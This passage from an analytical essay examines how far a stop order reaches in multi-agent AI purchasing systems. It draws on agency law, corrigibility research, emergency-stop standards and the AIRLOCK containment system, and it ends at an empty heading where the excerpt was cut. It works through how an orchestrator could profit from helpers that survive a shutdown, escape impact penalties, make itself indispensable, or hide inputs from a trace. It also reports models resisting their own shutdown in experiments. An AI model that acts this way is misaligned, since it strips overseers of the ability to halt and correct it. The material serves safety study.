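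Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways to avoid them in software, particularly in the interfaces agents use to reach other services. This works well for a supplier whose software can refuse every order once the system is blocked, whatever the supplier's staff believe. But a courier who gets the system's requests by text message has no interface that will refuse them.

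The rules for outsiders apply better to AI systems. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the doctrine of apparent authority already makes businesses responsible for their customer service bots, without treating AI as a legal person. Section 2.03 of the Restatement gives this some support by referring to the power of "an agent or other actor".

But people are harder to notify when they don't know they are dealing with an AI system. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of the 303 postings listed the poster as human, including all 99 that came through software channels. A courier who thinks the customer is a human buyer would not realize that an announcement about the company switching off its purchasing AI affected their job, so the notice has to identify the job.

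Agency law also mainly decides who is bound and who pays, which is separate from whether the work has stopped. The company might owe the courier a fee even though the courier turned back at 14:05, or a court might find that the company owes nothing for samples already delivered.

### Dealing with the clerk and the courier

The manager should withdraw the system's request from the warehouse task list and then speak to the clerk, who may already have read it. If the bay is half clear and pallets are blocking an aisle, finishing may be safest. The manager can then ask the clerk to finish, so that the clerk is following a person's instruction instead of the system's request.

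The courier's case depends on how far the job has progressed. The payments in the table are what a typical contract would probably require.

| State of the job at the stop | What to withdraw | Who must hear about it | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised, nobody hired | The posting | Everyone who applied | None, and any money in escrow comes back |
| Courier on the way | The pickup | The courier and the supplier holding the samples | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
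| Courier has the samples | The delivery, if the company no longer wants it | The courier, who needs to know where to take them | The full fee, perhaps with a charge for the return |
| Samples delivered | Nothing | The accounts department | The full fee |

An advertised job needs attention even if nobody has been hired, because some workers may do the task as part of applying. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of 29 applications per posting. As a test, one of the researchers applied for a job by following an Instagram page and submitting a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

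Marketplaces differ in how they cancel jobs. According to Taskrabbit's *Canceling a Project*, canceling through its interface notifies the worker, which prevents unnecessary visits, and applies the refund rules. According to Whop's *Cancel*, the marketplace cancels a job at once and refunds the money if nobody has started it. Otherwise, it blocks new submissions and closes the job only after the work in progress has been resolved and paid for. A shutdown should treat the job as open until then.

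The manager should cancel the job before revoking the ordering system's access to the marketplace. On RentAPerson.ai, a similar marketplace, only the key that posted a job can accept or reject applicants, according to *OpenClaw Agent Skill*. If the same restriction applies to cancellation, a manager who destroyed the key first would have to ask the marketplace's support staff to withdraw the job.

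If the courier doesn't answer the phone, the manager can call the supplier's staff and ask them not to hand over the samples. The courier may still make the trip, but the samples will stay in the building.

Payment needs a separate arrangement, because a thorough shutdown could leave a courier who did the work in good faith unpaid. If the courier's fee comes out of the purchasing grant, the fence will block the payment along with the unwanted orders once the manager has retired the grant. On a marketplace with escrow, the money may stay in escrow because the agent that was supposed to approve the proof no longer exists.

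Someone in accounts should take over the open bills and any approvals the agents left unfinished. Paying the courier on Friday does not mean the ordering system is still running, because the debt arose before the stop and a person with current authority is settling it. The company should refuse only charges for work that the courier agreed to after learning of the stop.

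## How a boundary changes what the system has reason to do

The boundary criteria so far classify parts that already existed at 14:00. An orchestrator that can plan ahead may have information about what a stop would halt, and that could affect which parts it creates.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised this problem in *Corrigibility*, before such systems were in use. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and they require that it create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too. They give an early formal statement of the shutdown problem for an agent that has a shutdown button and maximizes a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Among other conditions, the function must give the agent no reason to press the button itself and must lead it to build helpers "only insofar as those agents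 also obey shutdown commands".

### A helper that earns only after a stop

An agent could meet all the other conditions and still fail the one about helpers. Suppose the orchestrator has ten steps of purchasing ahead of it, each worth 10 on whatever scale it maximizes, and there is an even chance that the manager will stop the system after step five. Its expected value is

½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75

The orchestrator can spend 8 on a helper that does nothing unless the system stops, and then earns 6 a step for the remaining five steps. If the boundary leaves the helper outside, so that a stop doesn't halt it, the expected value is

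½ × 100 + ½ × (50 + 30) − 8 = 82

If the boundary covers the helper, the helper never earns anything, and the expected value is 75 − 8 = 67. The orchestrator therefore does best to build the helper only if it will be outside the boundary. In every case the orchestrator itself halts on time and leaves the button alone. It has this incentive even if it doesn't value its own survival, because the gain comes entirely from the purchases.

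In general, an outside helper is worth building if p × n × r > c, where p is the chance of a stop, n the number of steps left after it, r the helper's earnings per step and c its cost. Here, the orchestrator would build the helper if it estimated the chance of a stop at above 27%. If it is unsure whether the helper is outside the boundary, and q is the chance that it is, the expected value of building is 67 + 15q, so building is worthwhile only if q is above 53%.

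These sums assume that the agent maximizes one quantity. Thorstad objects that many arguments about shutdown make this kind of assumption, although an agent may also have goals such as respecting people's preferences. An orchestrator that counted going behind the manager's back as a loss of more than 7 would not build the helper.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through math problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. These experiments measured whether a model resisted its own shutdown, not whether it would set up a helper beforehand.

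### Why indifference to the button is not enough

Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being stopped. Let U_N be the value of its normal work and U_S a function that rewards shutting down. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. For each early action a, the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

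where E means expected value. The agent then expects the same total either way. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the press, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. In the example, the orchestrator would compare 100 without the helper to 92 with it, and would not build it.

But an agent that plans as if no stop will come also has no reason to prepare for one. Suppose a different helper would add 20 over the ten steps, minus 8 for a version that ignores stop orders or 9 for a version that obeys them. The orchestrator compares 100 + 20 − 8 = 112 with 100 + 20 − 9 = 111 and picks the version that ignores stop orders because its total is 1 higher.

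Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would make this choice no matter how little it saved or how bad the result after a stop. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It would not give up anything, even a little computing time, to make the machines halt when someone presses the button.

A cruder form of the remedy can also lead the agent to actively avoid shutdown again. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent that receives its compensation only when it reaches a state in which people can shut it down. If avoiding that state would leave the agent slightly worse off, it accepts the shutdown. If avoiding it would leave the agent slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the shutdown mechanism's hardware, it avoids the state. Carey points out that the same model describes an agent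 that can remove the parts of itself that respond to the shutdown button.

### When an earlier choice makes shutdown impossible

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model shutdown as a chain of five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ stands for the system's early decisions and H for the person's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the system's response, S records whether the AI system "(and any subagents)" shut down, and U is the result's value to the person.

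Separating D₂ from S allows for an agent that chooses to stop but fails to shut everything down. This happens when the orchestrator exits at 14:00, if the packing-tape program it launched at 13:50 counts as a subagent. D₂ is what the manager asked for, but the program is still buying tape, so S shows no shutdown.

They define obedience by the outcome:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

This condition requires that shutdown be certain if someone makes the request. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the condition also covers cases where the person wouldn't normally have asked. The orchestrator fails the condition because of its decision at 13:50. It would pass if S covered only the orchestrator, or if a tester looked only at its behavior after the order. Developers who test shutdown by sending a stop request and watching the response could therefore miss this kind of failure.

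Carey and Everitt also compare utility indifference with causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is its normal reward and R_S is a penalty of k if shutdown fails. The agent plans for a world with a stop request and a world without one, but gets no credit for changing which of them occurs. The table applies both methods to the two versions of the helper that adds 20.

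| Helper | Utility indifference | Causal indifference, S covers the helper | Causal indifference, S leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores stop orders, costs 8 | 112 | 112 − k | 112 |
| Obeys stop orders, costs 9 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

When k is above 1, the causally indifferent agent pays extra for the helper that obeys if the definition of S includes the helper. If the definition leaves the helper out, the agent makes the same choice as before.

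Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces obedient agents under certain conditions, including that indifference keeps the person informed enough to ask for a stop when needed. They leave open how to define shutdown, noting that switching a system off directly may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested several agent designs in a simulated car factory. The agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars at each step. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 after that. The agent can also build one fewer car and use the freed capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

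In one experiment, the agent could build a second petrol line run by a helper. One version of the helper stops when the main agent signals it, and the other never stops. Both versions cost the same.

| Design | Does it lobby? | Which helper does it build? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | Yes | The stoppable one |
| Full compensation for the press | No | Either |
| Full compensation, plus a large penalty if too little could be earned after a press | No | The stoppable one |
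| 90% of the compensation | A little | The stoppable one |

The uncorrected agent avoids creating an unstoppable helper because it expects the button to be pressed and the helper to cause losses afterwards. Fully compensating the agent for a press removes this concern, along with its reason to lobby over whether the button is pressed. The added penalty restores the concern, because an unstoppable petrol line would ruin the factory's earnings after a press.

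Holtman then considers a helper that makes only petrol engines. After the stop button is pressed, the agent loses points for finished petrol cars but not for engines, so it loses no points if the engine line never stops. None of the four designs gives the agent a reason to make that helper stoppable. Similarly, if the company penalized the orchestrator only for purchases made after a stop, the orchestrator would have no reason to ensure that supplier negotiations could stop.

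Holtman gives several reasons to hope that agents will avoid helpers they can't stop. The main one is that an agent unsure what it will need later will want helpers it can stop and redirect, even if they use more resources. Suppose a stoppable helper uses 1 more unit of resources, and there is a 20% chance that redirecting it will save 10 units. Control then saves 2 units on average, so the agent chooses the stoppable helper. If the chance is only 5%, control saves 0.5 units on average, and the agent doesn't choose it.

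This gives control to the orchestrator, and the manager may be unable to use it. In Holtman's simulation, the stoppable helper halts on a signal from the main agent, so killing the main agent first would leave the helper running. The orchestrator also gains nothing from controlling work that begins after it has halted. The argument is therefore weakest for the helper in the first example, though Holtman's compensated agents would not build that helper anyway, because they plan as if they will never be stopped.

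Holtman also suggests arranging the market so that ready-made parts with stop functions are always cheaper. If the obedient helper in the earlier example cost 7 instead of 9, even an indifferent orchestrator would choose it, at 113 against 112. This could work well for a company whose agents all use one platform. It would help less with agents that write their own scripts, which now costs very little.

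Another proposal is to penalize the agent for any unstoppable helper it originally created. Holtman acknowledges that this needs definitions of "created" and "stopped" with few loopholes. Lineage could partly define "created", but with the gaps already described.

Holtman suggests using property rights to separate the agent's affairs from other people's. In his example, the agent starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. After a stop, the agent can end the subsidy, but it may have no right to disband the club. If "stopped" meant that everything the agent owned was inactive, the club could continue, and so could the freight company's booking. An orchestrator could also escape the rule by giving work to outsiders.

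Holtman then assumes in the proofs that control is useful enough to keep agents from building unstoppable helpers, but welcomes additional safeguards. The assumption is reasonable for helpers that an agent expects to keep managing, but doubtful for those it launches and forgets, such as the packing-tape program.

### Avoiding an impact penalty by building a helper

Another approach is to try to limit how much an agent changes the world, without listing the agent's parts. One impact measure of this kind, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could pursue some chosen goal after an action with how well it could have done so after doing nothing. A large difference brings a penalty, so the agent has a reason not to gain much power.

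In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can get around an impact penalty by building another agent. In the main example, a robot on a grid earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes near the red one, so taking it would incur a penalty. Without a second robot, the robot takes a long detour that keeps it at least eight squares from the red button.

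The robot does better by building a second robot and sending it through the short corridor. The first robot stays where it was, so its distance from the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty.

This works only if the first robot gives up control. If the second robot would obey a shouted "go south", the first could get the red button pressed quickly, and the measure would count that as the first robot's own power. The first robot must therefore fix the second's program in advance. So the penalty gives the first robot a reason to create the kind of helper that is hardest to stop.

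Armstrong considers adding the second robot's abilities to the measure, but that would require a definition of a subagent. The first robot could have used a rolling boulder instead of the second robot. The boulder's momentum determines its path just as a fixed program determines the second robot's path, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose differently.

Another version of the measure compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The first robot can program the second to wait two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. After switching it on, the first robot does nothing forever, so its actions match the baseline and it incurs no further penalty. Armstrong's *Appendix* adds that a powerful second agent would have many ways to keep the first agent's measured abilities steady.

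Giving abilities to an independent helper doesn't avoid a penalty under every measure. If the measure penalizes losing an ability, a robot that gives its only pair of legs to the helper is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button.

Alex Turner, who developed the measure with colleagues, responded by changing it. The new version uses the agent's own goal as the chosen goal, so it penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve that goal. A helper that kept the measured ability low would also keep the agent from achieving more, which removes much of the agent's reason to build one. Turner also stopped penalizing losses of ability.

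Turner acknowledged that the comparison with doing nothing remained a weak point. In a case Armstrong described, the agent programs its helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, but not if the helper is finished a turn late. Building the helper and pausing then have the same expected value at every turn, so the measure never detects the construction. Turner thought this was probably a fixable design fault, as earlier ones had been, and that its survival through several revisions was only weak evidence to the contrary.

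Armstrong and Turner largely agree on the cause. The measure depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button without gaining the ability to press it. An agent could also restrict itself by using a helper or a fixed schedule. Turner's revision removes some of the benefit of doing this, but unless someone also fixes the comparison, a limit of this kind on the orchestrator could encourage it to set up work it can no longer influence.

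### Helpers that inherit the same rules

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds the helper condition into the agent's goals. The agent scores its options on five scales: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the safety scales. Starting a helper is an explicit action, spawn(θ), where θ is the helper's code, model weights or prompt. Every helper inherits the same five scales, and so do any helpers it starts.

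Under this design, the orchestrator would have to ask the manager before creating the helper that earns only after a stop. If the manager agreed, the helper would also put shutdown ahead of its task.

Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible over T steps, even if it has learned the scales imperfectly:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))

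Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow, and γ is the value of a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. The last factor grows quickly because the agent gives little weight to later steps when planning, so a small overall error can hide serious failures near the end.

The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights, with the last one scaled by the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. At γ = 1/9, the last factor for ten steps is about 436 million. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance about the orchestrator in the example, which values all ten steps equally. The design may still work, but this proof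 doesn't establish that it does.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program eventually finishes. A perfect checker of agents could then determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

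The result matters when a helper did not inherit its rules, perhaps because an attacker replaced them. It also applies to work the orchestrator delegates without the spawn action. If the orchestrator messages marketing's translation agent, that agent does not inherit the five scales unless the designers count the message as a spawn.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's goal so that accepting a correction earns the reward the agent predicts it would get if it could prevent the correction at no cost. The change can also extend to any agents that a corrigible agent creates, so designers again have to decide what counts as creating an agent.

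### Comparing the remedies

The table applies three remedies to the helper that earns only after a stop.

| Remedy | Value without the helper | Value with the helper | Does the orchestrator build it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75 | 82 | Yes |
| A wider definition that covers the helper | 75 | 67 | No |
| A fee of 10 for each new helper | 75 | 72 | No |
| An agent that values nothing after its own shutdown | 75 | 67 | No |

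The wider definition works only if a stop actually halts the helper. The orchestrator may also look for another arrangement outside the boundary. If it can set up a standing order with another company for 12, and that order also earns 6 a step after a stop, the expected value is 75 − 12 + 15 = 78, so the orchestrator places the standing order instead. To remove the reason to do this completely, the boundary would have to cover every arrangement that is likely to earn more after a stop than it costs. A fence would have much the same effect, because a helper whose orders never go through earns nothing.

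A fee on all helpers also discourages useful ones. A useful helper might cost 8, add 2 a step while the system runs, and halt when the system does. The system runs for 7.5 steps on average, so this helper raises the expected value by 15 − 8 = 7, to 82. The harmful helper also brings the expected value to 82, so any flat fee that deters one also deters the other. The company could charge only for helpers that ignore stop orders, but it would first have to identify them.

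Soares and colleagues' more basic objection to penalties is that it is a mistake to program a system to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded. A penalized agent still has its original reason to want a helper, so it will search for something that does a helper's job without meeting the definition of one. Designers can't solve this by making the requirement absolute, since the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

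An agent that values nothing after its own shutdown has no reason to run that search. But it also has no reason to build stop functions into the helpers it creates for ordinary work, as the heavy machinery example shows. This remedy therefore needs a separate rule that every helper must obey stop orders, and someone other than the agent should enforce it.

Thorstad describes a related method by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent should prefer one course of action to another only when both are the same length. Its usefulness score compares its results with the best possible for each length. Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up large gains that would come from running longer.

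A further problem in the worked example is that if length means the time until the orchestrator stops, the best result for a five-step run is 50 + 30 − 8 = 72, and reaching it requires the helper.

| Choice | Five-step run | Ten-step run | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the helper | 72/72 = 100% | 92/100 = 92% | 96% |
| Don't build it | 50/72 = 69% | 100/100 = 100% | 85% |

If a run's length is the time until the agent itself stops, the neutral agent would score higher by building the helper. If the run continues until the helper has stopped too, building it makes every run last ten steps. The agent would then no longer be neutral between five and ten steps, and its neutrality score would fall from its maximum to zero. The result therefore depends on whether the designers counted the helper as part of the system.

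A very wide boundary can create a different incentive, for the system to make itself indispensable. If a stop would also halt work that other people need, the manager may hesitate to order one, so an agent could avoid shutdown by getting more people to depend on it. Carey and Everitt address this with a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the system down should never be expected to leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. Suppose the boundary includes the whole of helper C, and the orchestrator encourages two more teams to rely on it. If that cuts the chance of a stop from one half to one quarter, the expected value rises from 75 to 87.5, a bigger gain than from using the outside helper.

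## What is lost when the line is drawn too wide

Drawing the boundary wider may cut off a service that people depend on, or switch off the part that was keeping the others safe. These risks matter because the natural way to fix most gaps in the boundary criteria is to include more parts. An agent can protect itself by becoming indispensable only because shutting it down can do harm.

### Halts that are safe one at a time

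Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that methods of handing an agent's work to a backup may be safe singly but unsafe in combination. The obvious way to shut down many agents, which is to give each one a safe method and use every method at once, may therefore be unsafe. A hospital can cover for one doctor's sick day but not for all its doctors being out on the same day.

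Suppose a hospital has five agents that each order one product, such as oxygen or blood. Each can go unattended for two hours before an order is late, and a clerk needs one hour to take over an agent's work. Halting any one agent is safe. If a manager halts all five at 14:00, the clerk finishes taking over the last three at 17:00, 18:00 and 19:00, one, two and three hours too late. Three clerks could take over all five agents in time. With one clerk, the fifth agent has to run until 17:00.

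Critch and Krueger also warn that some agents may keep running after the rest have halted. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, but not if air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. Any procedure that stops controllers from working therefore has to stop pilots too.

Suppose a separate program checks the ordering system's purchases against a monthly budget, and helper B goes ahead whenever the checker doesn't reply. A stop that halts the checker but misses helper B leaves B buying without a limit, which is worse than no stop at all. This is a reason to draw the boundary wide enough to include B, or at least to halt B before the checker. Critch and Krueger present both problems as open and offer no general solution.

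### The span of an emergency stop

Engineers of factory machinery have had to decide how much one emergency stop button should stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, calls the predetermined section of machinery that a button controls its span of control. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of emergency stop switches, the span must normally cover the whole machine. The standard allows an exception where stopping all linked machinery could create additional hazards or needlessly affect production. Lost production can therefore justify a narrower stop even when a wider one would endanger nobody.

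A machine with several spans must meet further conditions. An operator at a button must be able to see what it stops, pressing it must not add risk in any span, and using one button must not prevent another from working. A company that could stop helper B only through the orchestrator would fail the last condition, because killing the orchestrator would leave it unable to stop B.

ISO also requires some functions to continue after the stop, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people. Brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may need to keep working too. The ordering system's closest equivalents are the fence that blocks its orders, the log of what it has done, and the program that releases the truck booking. A manager who shut down every program connected with purchasing would lose all three.

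The person pressing the stop button should not have to work out the consequences first, so engineers must decide in advance which parts the button will stop. This is good advice for AI systems too, because a manager who learns during a shutdown that a helper also serves another team must either delay or guess whether to stop it.

A companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping. The definitions in the first two columns come from Schneider Electric, and the last column is only a rough analogy.

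| Category | What happens to the machine's power | In the ordering system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It goes off immediately, and the stop is uncontrolled | Kill every process at once |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then goes off | Block new work, let calls 2 and 3 finish or fail, then kill the processes |
| 2 | It stays on after a controlled stop | Pause the agents and leave their processes and credentials in place |

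According to a motor manual from JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Both categories end with power cut to the machine's actuators. The sensor maker Leuze lists category 2, which leaves the power on, as a separate control function. By the same reasoning, pausing an agent that keeps its credentials is useful but shouldn't count as shutting it down.

Category 1 suits a purchasing system better in most cases, because killing helper B halfway through a deposit leaves nothing tracking the payment. Category 0 makes more sense when the system does damage every second it runs.

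### Escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, with an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI as examples. The kinds differ in how far the effects of a stop spread and how much the order of stopping matters.

An escalator's stop button halts only that escalator, which is usually safe, so anyone may press it. Even then, people may not use it. In February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a Boston-area station passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Needless presses can injure riders, and Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared pranks. Letting anyone press the button is reasonable largely because a mistaken press stops only one escalator, and few cities would install a public button that stopped them all at once.

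One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On current trains, the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can get off. Railways thus let passengers raise an alarm but leave the driver to decide where to stop between stations. This works only if the passengers who raise the alarm get a response. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage saw no response to their alarm, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

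When a process plant such as a refinery shuts down, the order of the steps matters most. The plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control while it runs, and an abrupt halt can release them, so trained operators bring it down in a planned sequence. US law lets a court close a dangerous workplace, but the court's order may not exclude the people needed to shut it down safely. For the ordering system, those people might include the only engineer with access to the queue server.

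Perez's most serious example of a badly ordered stop is the July 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope with too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes fed by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, without anyone first checking what else the engine was doing. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

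By contrast, when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The order covered the whole fleet, but its requirements depended on whether an aircraft was in flight.

An AI agent can combine all these difficulties, and it may also act to avoid being stopped. Since no single site can halt the whole system, several organizations may have to act in the right order. The command to stop must come from someone entitled to give it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

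The harm from a wide stop can outlast it. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If the manager's order also closed healthy agents' accounts with suppliers, reopening them could take far longer than the stop.

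### Cutting off only what bad data has reached

AIRLOCK, the system that Zhan and colleagues built for containing faults, tries to avoid both a narrow stop that misses the damage and a wide one that destroys healthy work. It works as follows:

1. Every machine runs a supervising program. Agents hold no passwords for devices or for the message service, so they must go through this program to read, send or act, and it logs each event.
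2. A coordinator combines the logs into a graph. One kind of arrow shows which work used which data, another links successive turns that share a memory, and a third shows who gave work to whom.
3. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, the coordinator follows the data and memory arrows forward and marks all the work that the fault has reached.
4. It then contains that work in one of two ways. A "full quarantine" pauses the marked work and holds its pending actions. An "optimized cut" looks for the least disruptive set of switches that keeps the fault away from protected actions, such as device commands.

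The optimized cut solves this problem:

minimize Σ c(a) over the switches a in C, so that no path remains from marked work to a protected action

The coordinator estimates how much healthy work each switch would interrupt. Suppose a helper has read a faulty price list. Pausing the helper would interrupt an estimated 5 units of healthy work, withdrawing only its permission to sign contracts would interrupt 1, and closing the contract system to everyone would interrupt 20. All three keep the bad prices out of signed contracts, so the coordinator withdraws the permission, which interrupts the least. A switch counts only if it should take effect in time, which under the default settings means that the action it would block is more than 450 milliseconds away.

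The coordinator can start with a wide set of temporary holds around the fault, wait until every machine has confirmed them and the logs have caught up, and then lift the holds it no longer needs. In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds. For a shutdown, this approach seems better than fixing the boundary at the start, provided the temporary holds don't stop anything that cannot wait.

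Zhan and colleagues compared responses in the smart-home service where a planner gave an assistant a bad schedule. A separate automation agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers tainted by the schedule | Correct answers | Commands from the separate agent |
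| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the source came too late, and blocking all device commands also blocked those of an agent that had done nothing wrong. The selective methods prevented every wrong lamp command and kept all ten healthy ones, but stopping the team gave the same figures as the full quarantine. The optimized cut let the assistant keep answering. However, none of the interventions led to a correct answer, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory and AIRLOCK does not repair memory.

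When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, the narrowest response, rejecting the source, left all 45 answers correct. The quarantine and the optimized cut each averaged 9 correct answers because they blocked the first reading in only one of five runs. Stopping the team left no correct answers.

Tracing has a clearer advantage in larger workflows, where seven agents worked across three sites. Zhan and colleagues counted a run as clean if no harmful protected action followed the alarm. They also measured how much healthy work survived without needing to be redone.

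| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the faulty output at its source | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

Here, stopping the team usually failed because agents elsewhere had already read the faulty output. When faults spread fastest, the quarantine kept only 54% of the healthy work, while the optimized cut kept all of it. With milder spread, the two methods did not differ significantly, and the quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages as the optimized cut.

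The controls built into existing frameworks did worse on the same plans. Cancelling everything through A2A was clean in all 42 runs with faulty data but typically kept none of the healthy work. Returning to a saved point in LangGraph and running the work again was also clean, but it kept only 16% of the work without repeating it, and it repeated 25 outside actions. In the ordering system, repeating an action could mean buying the same cartons twice.

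Those workflow tests used fixed programs in place of language models. In 161 separate runs, language-model agents prepared meeting rooms from a calendar, and the researchers corrupted a booking. Neither containment method let through a wrong lamp command or announcement after the alarm. When the error reached every meeting room, the system answered none of the six users' questions under the quarantine, but answered five correctly under the optimized cut.

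Zhan and colleagues limit these results to faults and misbehaving agents that do not adapt to evade the control. Their threat model includes stale data, malicious instructions in a tool's output and runaway use of resources. They also assume that the alarm names the right source and that every action passes through the supervising programs. The results do not cover an agent that hides where its data came from, so they provide little evidence about a system that resists its own shutdown.

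Tracing also takes time. In a stress test with 63 agents, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the logs at the largest scale, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. The system did report that containment was undetermined. A manager whose records lag this far behind may do better with a wide stop that needs no tracing, even though more work is lost.

### Whether using a system's data makes a part belong to it

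Tracing data suggests another boundary criterion, under which a part belongs to the stopped system if it has used that system's data. Zhan and colleagues have an exact rule for which work a fault has reached. Work v is affected if it is an origin of the fault, or if

v used the output of some affected work u at a time t ≥ T(u)

where T(u) is the moment u became affected. Suppose helper A records 4,000 cartons in the stock database at 13:40, when there are only 400.

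| Part | What it used, and when | Affected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance's daily report | The stock count, at 13:30 | No, the error came later |
| Company website | The stock count, at 13:45 | Yes |
| Marketing's translation agent | A page from the website, at 13:43 | No, the website had not yet read the error |
| Customer service agent | A delivery date from the website, at 13:50 | Yes, through the website |

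This list is what someone needs to correct the error. If it also determined what must halt, the company would have to close its website for displaying a wrong number, along with anything that relied on the website.

The criterion also does not distinguish between two reasons for stopping. AIRLOCK responds to an alarm that particular data is wrong, but the manager may have stopped the ordering system for reasons unrelated to its data. If the stock count was correct, the website is doing its own work on its own authority, and halting it would achieve nothing. Halting a part would still matter if it were carrying out an instruction from the stopped system, such as an order left in shared memory.

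An agent that reads faulty data may not need to halt either. In simulations, Zhan and colleagues held back only the affected agents' protected actions and let the agents keep running. When the fault did not spread further, this did as well as the optimized cut in 839 of 840 runs. When affected agents kept passing bad data along, it preserved 6.2 percentage points less healthy work than the optimized cut, and its share of clean runs was 5.3 points lower. So the website could stay up with its delivery-date promises blocked, unless other agents were using its figures.

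The data rule would also be easy to game as a membership test. The supervising program treats an agent as having used everything it received, unless the agent declares which inputs it used. An agent that declared too few of its inputs could drop out of the trace. A person who read the figure on a screen and typed it into another program would leave no link.

### When a replacement has to come first

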